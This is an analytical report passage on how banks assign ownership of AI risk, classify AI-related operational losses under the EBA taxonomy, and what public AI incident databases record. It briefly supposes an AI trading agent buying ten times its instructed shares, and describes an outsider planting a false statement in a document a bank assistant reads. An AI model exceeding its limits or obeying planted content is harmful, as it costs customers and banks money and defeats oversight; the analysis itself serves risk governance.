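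Another option is to start from how the AI system is used and combine the relevant parts of each framework. The bank assistant would need checks on the supplier, the software and the answers, whereas a tool the bank built entirely in-house could skip the supplier checks. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* also recommends governing AI by use, because one underlying model can support applications with very different risks. McKinsey warns that ownership becomes harder to define as uses multiply, particularly for approvals, monitoring and dealing with problems.

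Or the bank can write a separate framework for AI, adapting elements of the other three. It would then need to decide how to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

Hsu is more specific about methods than about departments, so a bank could adopt all his methods and still have to decide who runs them. He describes "champion-challenger" testing, in which a bank runs a second AI model alongside the first and compares their responses. This might have exposed the bank assistant's error within days, unless both models had drawn on the same faulty document. He also recommends filters on prompts and answers, deliberate attempts to break the system, and closer scrutiny of riskier uses, which typically include anything that deals with consumers.

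### Who checks a coding tool

Hsu's unanswered question about who is first line and who is second for an AI coding platform is about assigning that work.

The first line is easier to identify. The programmers who use the tool own the risk of the code they accept, because the Basel Committee counts technology staff as part of the business units. The department that relies on the software, such as payments, owns the risk that a payment fails. The two may argue about who pays for a repair, but both belong to the first line.

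Finding a second line is harder. If Hsu is right that coding tools fall outside model risk management, then the group with experience testing AI has no mandate to test them. That job falls to the operational risk function, which may be unable to judge thousands of lines of rewritten code. Hsu suggests linking the three lines to how risky each use is, but leaves the details to a later paper. One version would let programmers test minor internal scripts themselves and require independent testers for code that moves money.

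Banks and their advisers disagree about which team should do the work. Lloyds Banking Group in the UK has given its model risk office ultimate responsibility for rolling out AI systems, according to *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*. This makes the second line accountable for the rollout, although its usual job is to challenge those who are accountable. Model managers in a report listed under Risk.net's *Three lines of defence* instead want a say during development but expect the first line to take charge of testing AI models.

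McKinsey also recommends that the first line own each use of AI, including any incidents. It describes a central AI team, often called a "1.5 line", that supplies shared standards and tools. In another McKinsey study it cites, 90% of banks had some central function for AI. Such a team could be well suited to testing the bank assistant after each update. But the label "1.5" doesn't make clear whether the team owns the risk or checks the owner, so it could also become one more team that the others expect to act.

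### Who holds AI risk now

Banks generally treat AI either as a model risk for specialist teams to manage, as Lloyds does, or as an enterprise risk for senior leaders to oversee, according to Risk.net's *Banks split over AI risk management*. Neither specialists nor senior leaders can easily manage all the risks alone, since model specialists lack power over suppliers and senior leaders will not read a chatbot's answers.

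Risk.net's 2026 operational risk study of 61 banks found that accountability for AI risk was fragmented and that most of the banks did not have enough controls to contain it. AI risk also rose to fifth place in Risk.net's annual poll of top operational risks, as Osborn (2026) reports in *Op Risk Benchmarking*.

The free figures from the 61-bank study are mostly about using AI to manage risk. For example, 81% of banks use it in at least one area of operational risk. In information security, 28% have AI in production and 43% have it in pilots or limited use. Risk.net's full article on accountability and its interactive charts are available only to subscribers. The free summary does not give the share of banks with fragmented accountability or define the term, which could mean that three teams each do a clear part of the work or that nobody knows who is in charge.

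Risk.net's separate study of 44 banks, summarised under *Model Risk*, had similar findings. Most of the banks have AI governance committees, but ownership is fragmented, and they are building generative AI governance in parallel to model risk management. The study also found that model risk teams are receiving more AI work without more resources. A bank that follows Lloyds's example without increasing the team's budget could therefore give AI an owner that lacks the means to manage it.

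Whether model risk groups are already responsible for AI risk depends on what counts as AI. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. It found that 76% include AI and machine-learning models in their model risk framework, though only 29% consider the framework fully adequate for these models. McKinsey, however, found that fewer than 30% of European banks had brought generative AI and agents into their model risk frameworks.

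The two results are compatible, because Deloitte's category includes older kinds of machine learning. Together they suggest that model risk groups have taken on those older kinds but have been slower with the chatbots and agents that concern Hsu. McKinsey's figures need some caution, since most of its percentages match a sample of 28 banks, in which the 4% with dedicated tools for validating generative AI would be a single bank. US model risk guidance excludes generative AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, supports removing a framework that doesn't fit but warns that it is dangerous not to replace it.

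UK evidence suggests that firms more often have several accountable people than none. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), reports that 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework. Executive leadership was accountable for AI uses at 72% of firms, and most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies.

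The 84% figure refers to the firm's AI framework as a whole, and an executive can be accountable for the framework while nobody has the job of testing the bank assistant after an update. The three or more bodies may have divided the duties of detecting, recording, repairing and answering among themselves, or each may be relying on the others. ORX's newer study, *Operationalising AI risk governance* (2026), also covers accountability and draws on a survey of over 30 institutions and discussions with 160 risk professionals, but ORX shares the findings only with members and subscribers.

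The evidence about detection is more concrete. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that only one of the 44 banks in a Risk.net study, a specialist European lender, said it registers and reviews a complete record of its generative AI models' prompts and outputs. Roughly half keep logs but use them mainly for audits or for investigations after an event. A bank that keeps logs only for investigations could use them to find all 4,000 borrowers whom its assistant misinformed, but only after a complaint or refund prompted somebody to look. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks use tools to monitor whether the people who oversee generative AI do so effectively.

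## How banks classify an operational loss, and where an AI loss lands

Once a bank has noticed an AI error and paid for it, staff must record the loss and choose a category for it. Supervisors use these records to compare banks, and managers use them to see which failures cost the most. If AI losses are spread across many categories with no common label, neither group can add them up.

### The seven event types

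The Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, a chapter of its capital rules, sorts operational losses into seven event types, which the EU also uses. The types describe what happened rather than the technology involved, so an AI failure can belong to any of them. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Event type | Losses that belong there | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
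| Internal fraud | Fraud involving somebody inside the bank | An employee forges invoices with an image generator |
| External fraud | Fraud by outsiders alone | A criminal clones a customer's voice to authorise a transfer |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law, and discrimination against staff | A tool that ranks staff for promotion marks women down |
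| Clients, products and business practices | Failure to meet a duty to clients, or a flawed product | An automated adviser recommends unsuitable funds |
| Damage to physical assets | Disasters, accidents, vandalism and war | An automated cooling system lets servers overheat |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of systems or interruptions of business | A coding assistant's faulty change takes the payments app offline |
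| Execution, delivery and process management | Mistakes in processing transactions or data, and losses from dealings with vendors | A document reader enters the wrong account number |

The Basel text also gives examples of activities under each type, and two of them concern models. It lists "model errors" as a product flaw under clients, products and business practices, and "model / system misoperation" under execution, delivery and process management. A loss from a faulty credit-scoring formula is therefore a different type from a loss caused by staff operating a sound scoring model incorrectly, though the same model risk group would probably investigate both.

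In some countries, the records affect how much capital a bank needs. Under the Basel standard, the capital requirement for operational risk is the business indicator component (BIC), which grows with the bank's volume of business, times an internal loss multiplier (ILM):

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. When LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1. Suppose both are €270 million, which is the BIC of a bank with a business indicator of €2 billion. Recording the bank assistant's €180,000 loss raises the ten-year average by €18,000 and LC by €270,000, or 0.1%. The multiplier rises by about 0.0003, so the bank needs about €79,000 more capital.

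The EU has fixed the multiplier at 1, as the Basel standard allows, so the same loss has no effect on capital there. An EU bank therefore has little financial reason to choose a convenient category or to classify the loss carefully.

### The European taxonomy

The Basel Committee did not update its categories when it revised its capital rules, so the EBA designed a new second level beneath the seven event types. It began with the categories that most of the industry already used, adopting those that fitted only one event type and splitting those that fitted several. It then merged most of the categories that were too small, judging by past losses, but kept a few that it considered strategically important or expected to grow.

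The EBA's final taxonomy has 26 categories, including eight under clients, products and business practices and five under execution, delivery and process management. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) describes it as closely aligned with ORX's own 2019 taxonomy. The article also lists changes the EBA made after consulting the industry, including new categories for data privacy breaches and financial crime.

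The EBA published this taxonomy as a draft in August 2025. It is now law, as part of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The Commission adopted the regulation on 28 May 2026, and it entered into force on 23 September, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). For each loss event, a bank must:

1. Choose one of the seven event types.
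2. Choose one second-level category within that type.
3. If the event fits several types or categories, choose the "most relevant".
4. Add every flag that applies. There are 15 flags. Four of them describe business lines, such as retail banking, and every event needs at least one of those four.

When it announced the draft, the EBA (2025) presented the flags as additional information about the nature of a loss.

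The European Commission wanted categories that never overlap and together cover every case, so it allowed no residual category for losses that fit nowhere else. This seems sensible, since busy staff could put anything awkward under "other", and AI losses would be obvious candidates. One category is still partly residual, because it covers breaches of law that do not belong to any other category.

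The "most relevant" rule is hard to reconcile with this aim. If the categories never overlapped, nobody would need a rule for choosing between them. The EBA offered the rule as one of several clarifications meant to make classification fully harmonised, but neither the EBA's report nor the final regulation explains how to judge relevance. A bank could choose the category that describes the earliest failure, the one that describes the harm to customers, or the one whose team can do most about the problem. Two banks with identical losses could follow the rule in good faith and report different categories.

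The regulation also leaves each bank to decide who makes the choice. The EBA is working on separate rules that would clarify the roles of the board, senior managers and the operational risk function. It began consulting on them in August 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework*, 2026).

The new categories will not show any trends for several years. Banks must sort their losses into the seven event types as far back as January 2016, but sorting past losses into the 26 categories is voluntary, and the regulation provides for it only from January 2025.

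### Model errors and the missing AI flag

The European taxonomy keeps the Basel division between two kinds of model failure. "Model methodology" covers errors in the model itself, such as incorrect formulae or bad assumptions, and belongs to clients, products and business practices. "Model implementation and use" covers cases where the bank installs a model wrongly or uses it in the wrong context, even if the model itself is correct, and belongs to execution, delivery and process management.

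During the consultation, some respondents said that banks manage a model throughout its life, from development to ongoing management, and suggested that two categories did not cover all of it. The EBA kept the division because different parts of a bank generally handle design and implementation. That argument is reasonable for a credit score that the bank's analysts design and its IT staff install, but less convincing for the bank assistant, whose model the vendor both designed and changed.

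The model risk flag groups losses from the two model categories. Under the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2026), every loss in either category must carry the flag, a loss from poor data management may carry it, and no other loss may. Because the flag depends on the category a bank chose, it cannot correct a doubtful choice. A supervisor who searches for the flag will find the errors that banks filed as model errors, but not those they filed as, say, mistreatment of clients.

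The misconduct flag follows a similar rule. Banks must apply it to every loss under clients, products and business practices, even one caused by an honest mistake in a formula. They cannot apply it to a loss under "model implementation and use", even if someone used a sound model carelessly.

The taxonomy mentions AI only once, in the description of "model methodology". If a model contains an AI system, a mistake by that system "could fall under the scope of model risk". The word "could" leaves the decision to the bank. A neural network that estimates applicants' incomes for a credit score plainly meets this condition because it is a component of a model, but a chatbot that answers questions about loans may not be part of anything the bank calls a model.

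There is no flag for AI. There is one for greenwashing, which means exaggerating how sustainable a product or firm is. The EBA added it because the number of alleged cases kept growing and it wanted to separate them from other misconduct. A similar argument would support a flag for AI. But flags also add work. Some respondents complained that staff would have to check events one by one, and the EBA cut its planned flags for environmental, social and governance matters from five to two.

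WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* reports that experts expect the flags to help banks track risks that cut across categories, including AI. None of the present 15 flags is specific to AI, so a bank would have to add its own or combine flags such as model risk and third-party risk, which also apply to losses unrelated to AI.

The EBA also considered classifying losses by cause but decided against it because it judged that the categories and flags already give enough detail to identify the main causes. This is only partly true for the bank assistant. The third-party flag would show that a supplier was involved, but no combination of flags would show that an update changed the answers, or that the bank had no effective check afterward.

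The Basel Committee requires banks to record a description of what caused each loss, with more detail for larger ones. A description may fully explain a single loss, but anyone who wanted to count the losses from vendor updates at fifty banks would have to read every description. ORX has a separate taxonomy of causes, which banks can use voluntarily to compare them.

### Classifying the bank assistant's loss

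At least six of the 26 categories could plausibly cover the bank assistant's wrong answers about repayment charges.

| Category | Argument for choosing it | Model risk flag | Misconduct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client mistreatment / failure to fulfil duties to customer | The bank misinformed borrowers about their own loans | Not allowed | Required |
| Improper distribution and marketing, including sale service failure | Borrowers received poor service after taking out their loans | Not allowed | Required |
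| Model methodology | The language model itself produced the false statement | Required | Required |
| Infrastructure and system failure | A change to the software introduced the fault | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Processing/execution failures | The bank's process for checking updates did not work | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Model implementation and use | The bank used a general language model to state exact loan terms | Required | Not allowed |

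Depending on the category the bank chooses, the loss can carry both flags, either one, or neither. The bank may add a third flag, for legal risk other than misconduct, only under the three categories in the table that cannot carry the misconduct flag. The remaining flags are the same under every category. The loss concerns retail customers, and the vendor probably counts as a provider of information and communication technology (ICT). If it does, the bank must add both the third-party flag and a flag for ICT risk.

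Client mistreatment seems the best fit, because the bank paid €180,000 to make good a false statement to its borrowers. "Model methodology" is the strongest alternative, particularly if the bank judges relevance by where the trouble started. The bank could also have considered "vendors and suppliers" under the older Basel list, but the EBA replaced that category with the third-party flag.

If the bank classifies the loss as client mistreatment, its coded entry will show a misconduct loss in retail banking that involved a supplier and an ICT system. The entry would look the same if a supplier's website had displayed an out-of-date list of charges. If the model risk group searched for its own flag, it would not find the case and might conclude that language models had never cost the bank anything.

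### The same harm from a planted document

In a variant of this case, the vendor's update is harmless, but an outsider inserts the false statement about repayment charges into a document the assistant reads. The same 4,000 borrowers receive the same wrong answer, and the bank pays the same €180,000.

If the outsider broke into the bank's own document store, the loss most likely falls under "data theft and manipulation", a category of external fraud that covers data "maliciously manipulated in bank systems by any means, including cyber-attacks". The bank now flags the loss as cyber and may not flag it as misconduct or model risk. Information security, which had no part in the original case, becomes the obvious team to investigate.

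Even this classification depends on the outsider's motive. The definition of external fraud requires an act of a type intended to defraud and misappropriate property. A borrower who planted the statement to avoid a fee would probably meet that test, but an activist who did so to embarrass the bank would not. "Data theft and manipulation" describes both acts equally well.

The bank may never learn who caused the loss or why. Respondents to the EBA's consultation warned, in other contexts, that risk managers often cannot tell whether somebody broke a rule intentionally. In response, the EBA takes intention into account only where a bank can identify it objectively. The bank might therefore first classify the loss as client mistreatment, then move it to external fraud months later when an investigator discovers that a document was altered.

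The classification also depends on where the document is. Suppose the outsider put the false statement on a public website that the assistant searches. The EBA's draft covered data manipulation by any means, but the version the European Commission adopted adds the words "in bank systems", and a public website is not a bank system. The neighbouring category, fraud by non-clients, excludes acts related to data manipulation. Read literally, neither category covers the loss, although the Commission intended the 26 categories to cover everything. A bank could get around this by reading "data manipulation" narrowly or by classifying the loss as client mistreatment instead.

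It makes sense to separate the planted document from the faulty update because they call for different repairs. The first requires the bank to control which documents the assistant can read and who can change them, and the second requires notice of updates. But a daily test comparing the assistant's answers with the terms of the loans would have caught either error, and nobody was making that comparison. To work out what the lack of a test had cost, a manager would need to find both losses, which would be recorded under different event types with perhaps only the retail flag in common.

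### Thresholds and grouping

EU banks must calculate their annual operational loss if their business indicator is at least €750 million. Of the 167 banks in an EBA sample that reported the figure for 2022, 93 met that threshold. The Basel Committee sets the minimum size of a loss event at €20,000 and lets national supervisors raise it to €100,000 for banks whose business indicator exceeds €1 billion.

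The bank assistant's loss can count in full or not at all, depending on how the bank divides it into events. The table covers the case where the bank pays the €180,000 as compensation and recovers none of it.

| How the bank records the loss | Amount of each entry | Total that counts at €20,000 | Total that counts at €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | €180,000 | €180,000 | €180,000 |
| Two business units, one entry each | €90,000 | €180,000 | €0 |
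| Nine business units, one entry each | €20,000 | €180,000 | €0 |
| Ten business units, one entry each | €18,000 | €0 | €0 |
| One entry for each borrower | €45 | €0 | €0 |

Only the first row follows the Basel Committee's rule that banks must group all losses with a common underlying trigger or root cause into a single event. In one of the Committee's examples, which resembles the bank assistant case, a breach of a bank's security exposes customers' confidential information, fraudsters use it, and the bank reimburses many separate customers. All of those reimbursements count as one loss event.

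The new European regulation's articles on classification contain no rule for grouping losses, but EU banks have had one before. An older reporting instruction, quoted in a question submitted to the EBA, groups losses that arise from the same "root-event".

A bank can apply the rule only if somebody knows that the losses are connected. Ten business units that lost €18,000 each would have to discover that the same update caused all ten losses. The Basel Committee expects banks to write down a grouping policy, share loss data across the business, and have somebody independent check that staff follow the policy. The European taxonomy is less useful for connecting the losses because it has no field for the cause, and the ten units may even have chosen different categories.

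A unit that ignores every loss below €20,000 also has nothing to share. One respondent to the EBA's consultation said that banks often apply lower thresholds, and the EBA confirmed that they may use the taxonomy for smaller losses. An internal threshold of €10,000 would catch the ten entries of €18,000, but no practical threshold is low enough for 4,000 payments of €45.

With AI, it can also be hard to decide what counts as a common cause. Suppose no update ever goes wrong, but the assistant makes 300 separate mistakes in a year, each costing €600. The total is again €180,000. The bank has one large event if the root cause is the language model's general tendency to state falsehoods, but if each mistake has its own cause, it has 300 small events, none large enough to count.

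The Basel examples, a natural disaster and a security breach, are single occurrences, which suggests that a general tendency would not count as one event. That reading is reasonable for human error, since nobody would group a year's typing mistakes together, but it fits a chatbot less well because all 300 mistakes come from one system that the bank could test, restrict or switch off.

A bank also groups only its own losses. If the vendor's update cost ten banks €18,000 each, every bank could correctly leave the loss out of its annual figures, and a supervisor relying on those figures would see none of it. Even for larger losses, the third-party flag shows only that a supplier was involved, not which one.

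### Losses that never enter the records

A near miss is not a loss event, so if a tester had caught the wrong answer about repayment charges before any borrower saw it, it would not appear in the loss data. The faulty update might still be in the technology incident records that DORA requires, or in a separate list of near misses if the bank keeps one.

Under the European Commission's rules, banks also leave out any loss they recover in full within five working days. If the vendor accepted the blame and paid the bank €180,000 within that time, the bank would not record the loss. If it paid €165,000 a month later, the net loss would be €15,000, which is below the threshold. If the vendor compensated the borrowers directly, the Basel Committee would not count the money as the bank's loss.

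These rules are suited to measuring what a bank has lost, but less suited to finding faulty AI systems. A bank that negotiates a better vendor contract will report smaller losses even if the assistant hasn't become more accurate.

How the bank compensates its customers can also affect whether it records a loss. When a bank overbills a client by mistake and refunds the money in the same accounting period, the Basel Committee does not treat the refund as an operational loss. The case of the assistant's borrowers is slightly different because their contracts allowed the fee. But if the bank waived the fee without ever collecting it, it might have no charge to record in its accounts.

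The most serious omission is harm to people outside the bank. Suppose the bank refuses to honour the assistant's promise and charges all 4,000 borrowers the fee. They pay a total of €180,000 that they did not expect, and some may have repaid early only because of what the assistant told them. The bank loses nothing. If 100 of them complain and the bank settles with each for €45, its loss is €4,500, still far below the threshold. A supervisor who compared assistants by reported losses would therefore prefer one whose bank breaks its promises, because that bank reports no loss while a bank that keeps them reports €180,000.

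The recorded loss also excludes spending on prevention. The Basel Committee includes the cost of restoring the situation that existed before the event, but not later upgrades and improvements. If the bank spends €60,000 on a system that tests the assistant after every update, the recorded loss remains €180,000. The data therefore don't show whether anybody paid to fix the cause.

Lending can hide much larger AI errors. Suppose an AI tool overstates applicants' incomes, so that a bank lends €5 million to people who cannot repay it. Because the error shows up as borrowers defaulting, the bank may treat the whole amount as an ordinary credit loss. Under the Basel rules, a bank leaves an operational event related to credit risk out of its operational loss data if it already accounts for the event in its credit risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs against its loans.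 Otherwise, the event belongs in the operational data, and an EU bank adds a credit risk flag.

This boundary presumably exists so that banks do not hold capital twice against the same loss. Some respondents to the EBA's consultation worried that removing credit-related events from the loss data would harm risk management. Another asked the EBA to clarify the boundary, and the EBA replied that the existing capital regulation was clear enough. Credit-scoring models are among a bank's most important models, so some of its costliest model errors may never appear as operational losses.

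Market risk has the opposite rule. The Basel Committee treats operational losses related to market risk as operational risk, so they stay in the operational loss data, and EU banks give them a market risk flag. The European Commission says this flag covers mistakes in entering or executing orders and unauthorised positions that exceed a limit. If an AI agent buys ten times as many shares as the bank instructed and the price falls, the bank has an operational loss.

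If the agent stays within its limits but makes a bad investment, the bank would normally book an ordinary trading loss, even if the agent misread a company's accounts. To tell an operational error from an unlucky trade, the bank has to know exactly what it told the agent to do. That is easy if the instruction was a limit of 1,000 shares, but much harder if it was to invest prudently.

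## What public databases of AI incidents record

A bank's loss records have no flag for AI and leave out most harm to people outside the bank. Public databases of AI incidents focus on that harm, and they are free to search and hold thousands of cases. They offer some evidence of how often an AI failure fits several risk categories but very little about who dealt with it, because most of their material comes from the press, and reporters seldom learn which department investigated an error.

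### Four databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on the public and subject experts to submit reports, usually press articles, which editors group into incidents. Under its rules, editors add a report to an existing incident only if both concern the same event, and they file a concern not tied to a specific event as an "issue". If a later case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an existing incident, editors list it as a "variant" of that incident.

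The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also depends on people to choose cases from the media. It has more than 2,200 incidents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). A scheme for classifying harms, which grew out of the repository, has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses almost no human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents (events that caused harm), hazards (events that plausibly could cause harm), and unrelated news. The models also classify each article, and the majority classification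 applies to the whole entry, so if two of three articles describe a hazard, the entry is recorded as a hazard. Another model writes the summary and chooses the labels from three of the articles.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database (AIID) rather than collecting its own, and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of cases as 1,600.

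| Database | Source of cases | What counts as one entry | Several labels per entry? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Reports from the public and experts | One event, with all reports about it | Yes, from several separate taxonomies | About 1,600 |
| AIAAIC | Media coverage chosen by people | One incident or controversy | Yes, for sector, technology, purpose and impact | Over 2,200 |
| OECD monitor | Automatic news search | A group of articles about one happening | Yes, including several types of harm | About 7,000, with hazards |
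| MIT tracker | The AIID | The same as in the AIID | Only one category in each taxonomy | 1,600 |

### The fields of one entry

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, and a Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay him. The table compares the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* with the OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024).

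| What a reader might want to know | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who built and ran the system | "Air Canada and Air Canada website chatbot" | Named only in the summary |
| Who suffered | The passenger, by name | Consumers |
| Kind of harm or risk | Misinformation, subcategory "false or misleading information" | Economic or property; reputational |
| Cause | The AI, unintentionally, after deployment | No separate field |
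| Principles at stake | No field | Accountability; robustness and digital security; transparency and explainability; safety |
| Part of the business | No field | Citizen or customer service |
| Team responsible | No field | No field |

The OECD's "business function" comes closest to naming a team. For the bank assistant that told borrowers they could repay early without a fee, it would presumably be customer service. That would point an investigator to the digital services unit that runs the assistant, which is a sensible place to start, but the business function only describes what the system was for and doesn't indicate who had to test it.

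The AIID names the organisation more clearly. But it lists both the airline and the chatbot as developers and deployers of the system, although its own summary records that the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

The two entries also differ on dates. The AIID uses 11 November 2022, when the event happened, and the OECD uses 15 February 2024, around the time of the ruling. Anyone counting incidents by year would therefore put the case in 2022 or 2024, depending on the database. Banks avoid this problem by logging both when an event happened and when they discovered it.

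A test copy of the AI Incident Database (AIID) site labels the same incident "lack of capability or robustness" rather than misinformation. A test copy may contain outdated or experimental data, so this is weak evidence of an error, but both labels are reasonable. A bank that routed cases by label might send a misinformation case to compliance and a lack-of-capability case to the model risk group.

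Some of the AIID's other taxonomies, which outside contributors supply and remain responsible for, cover causes in more detail. One of these, Goals, Methods and Failures, links a system's purpose to the technology it used and the technical reasons it failed. Coders are asked to consider both known and likely causes, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). That would help someone trying to fix the cause of a harm, but a technical cause can still fall within several teams' work.

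The OECD plans to accept reports directly, using the template in its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). The template has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory criteria include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and the incident. These four criteria concern the event and would not show whether a team had taken on the repair.

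### Overlap and disagreement between coders

The most useful figure would be the share of AI incidents that fit two or more risk categories. Recent studies of these databases do not report it, partly because several of them require coders to choose a single category.

The MIT tracker assigns each incident to one category. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests scoring how relevant each category is instead, which would reveal incidents where more than one applies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD records into 9,001 incidents and also assigned each to only one of 24 risk types.

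*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger dataset, built by searching hundreds of millions of news items and grouping 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. Each incident gets one risk level and one cause but can have several risk domains. The published tables show which kinds of risk are most common, led by "lack of capability or robustness" at 19.8%, but not how many incidents have two or more domains. Researchers could count these from the existing labels.

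The clearest figures on multiple labels are for responses to incidents. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted responses into 32 categories, such as investigations, lawsuits and compensation, with at most five per entry. Entries had 3.7 labels on average in the AIID and AIAAIC and 3.4 in the OECD monitor. Incidents therefore tend to lead to several kinds of response, but this doesn't show that they involve several kinds of risk, since a single kind can lead to both a refund and a lawsuit.

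Several studies also measured how far coders agree, using two main statistics. The Jaccard index is the number of labels two coders share, divided by the number of different labels either of them used. If one coder chooses "investigation" and "compensation" and the other chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit", they share one label out of three, so the index is 0.33. Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

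κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two coders who agree on 90% of cases, when chance alone would produce 50%, have a kappa of 0.8.

| Study | What the coders labelled | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses, 300 entries | Two people | Jaccard 0.66, kappa 0.76 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses, 300 entries | A language model and each person | Jaccard 0.76 and 0.81 |
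| Zhang and colleagues | Risk level, cause and domain, 2,285 incidents | Two experts | Kappa 0.74 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Risk type, a 10% sample | Two language models | Kappa 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Organisation that deployed the system | Two language models | Kappa 0.66 to 0.84 |
| MIT | Severity of harm, 10 incidents | Two people | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT | Risk level under the EU's AI Act, 10 incidents | Two people | Weighted kappa 0.56 |

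The figures are not directly comparable, since the tasks differ and weighted kappa counts close labels as partial agreement. MIT's sample is also very small. Still, people who read the same account of an AI incident often label it differently. The two people in Popchanovska's test chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of the entries. They saw the category names but not the definitions, so better instructions might have helped.

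The high agreement on risk type deserves some caution because both language models came from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the main model with a person on 100 incidents and found a kappa of 0.92, which makes shared errors less of a concern. The bottom of the agreement range is lower for deployers, and this is more relevant to ownership. Press reports can leave it unclear which organisation was running a system, let alone which department.

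Even a reliable measure of overlap between categories would not show how many incidents lack an owner. Suppose two banks have the same 100 AI incidents, 40 of which fit two or more categories. At the first bank, a manager assigns every incident to a capable team on the day it arrives, so all 100 have an owner. The second bank has no such manager, and 15 of the 40 might have no owner because each team leaves them to another.

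A single label doesn't guarantee an owner either, because the matching team may do nothing. Choosing between two labels makes no difference if the same team handles both, as a model risk group might with "false or misleading information" and "lack of capability or robustness".

Disagreement between coders resembles the bank's problem more closely. If two careful readers put a case in different categories, two teams could each decide in good faith that it belongs to the other. But coders work separately and see only press reports, while teams can talk to each other and read the vendor's contract. To measure how often harms go unowned, a researcher would need the bank's own log of which team accepted each duty, when, and what powers it had.

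### What the records show about responses

Popchanovska and colleagues used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD monitor. A language model extracted the actions that people or organisations took after the incident, then classified the 6,893 entries with usable results. The most common label, "incident investigation", appeared in 43% of the classified AIID entries, 33% of those from AIAAIC and 30% of those from the OECD monitor.

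Investigation is part of fixing a cause, but these figures are limited evidence that somebody took on that duty in about a third of cases. The study counted announced investigations as well as completed ones. The label was meant for inquiries into causes, and regulators' actions had a separate label, but the model received only the labels' names and could easily have mixed up the two. The label also does not identify who investigated.

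The model found no response in 2,803 articles, or 29% of the total, but this is not a count of unowned harms. The share was 5% in the AIID, 18% in AIAAIC and 35% in the OECD monitor, and organisations are unlikely to have behaved that differently across the three databases. The OECD monitor includes hazards, where there may be nothing to repair yet. The model also recorded no response for articles that did not describe an AI incident, and a company can correct its chatbot without the press reporting it.

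Denials make up only 3% to 4% of classified entries. As Popchanovska and colleagues note, silence and delay rarely lead to an article, so the true share is probably higher. A harm with no owner would often look like silence to outsiders.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify the responsible parties more directly. It classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents by stage of the AI lifecycle. A bank could use the stage to decide whether to look first at how the vendor built a model or at how its own staff used it, but it would still have to decide which of its own teams was responsible.

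### What companies disclose

Publicly traded US companies must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these disclosures with incidents. Of their 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company that had filed reports both before and after the event. In 950 of these (50%), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845, the company disclosed it both times.

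The result depends heavily on how broad the categories are. The undisclosed share falls to 42% with seven broad risk domains instead of 24 types, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts. Disclosure looks incomplete when the categories are narrow, but widening them can give a company credit for a warning about something quite different.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think harms to society rarely cost the company money. Banks' operational loss records are similarly biased toward events that cost the bank money.

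Companies that only deployed an AI system had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that provided the system, possibly because deployers rely on general warnings about defective products. A bank that rents a chatbot is a deployer, so the 24% figure is more relevant to it, although that figure is not specific to banks.

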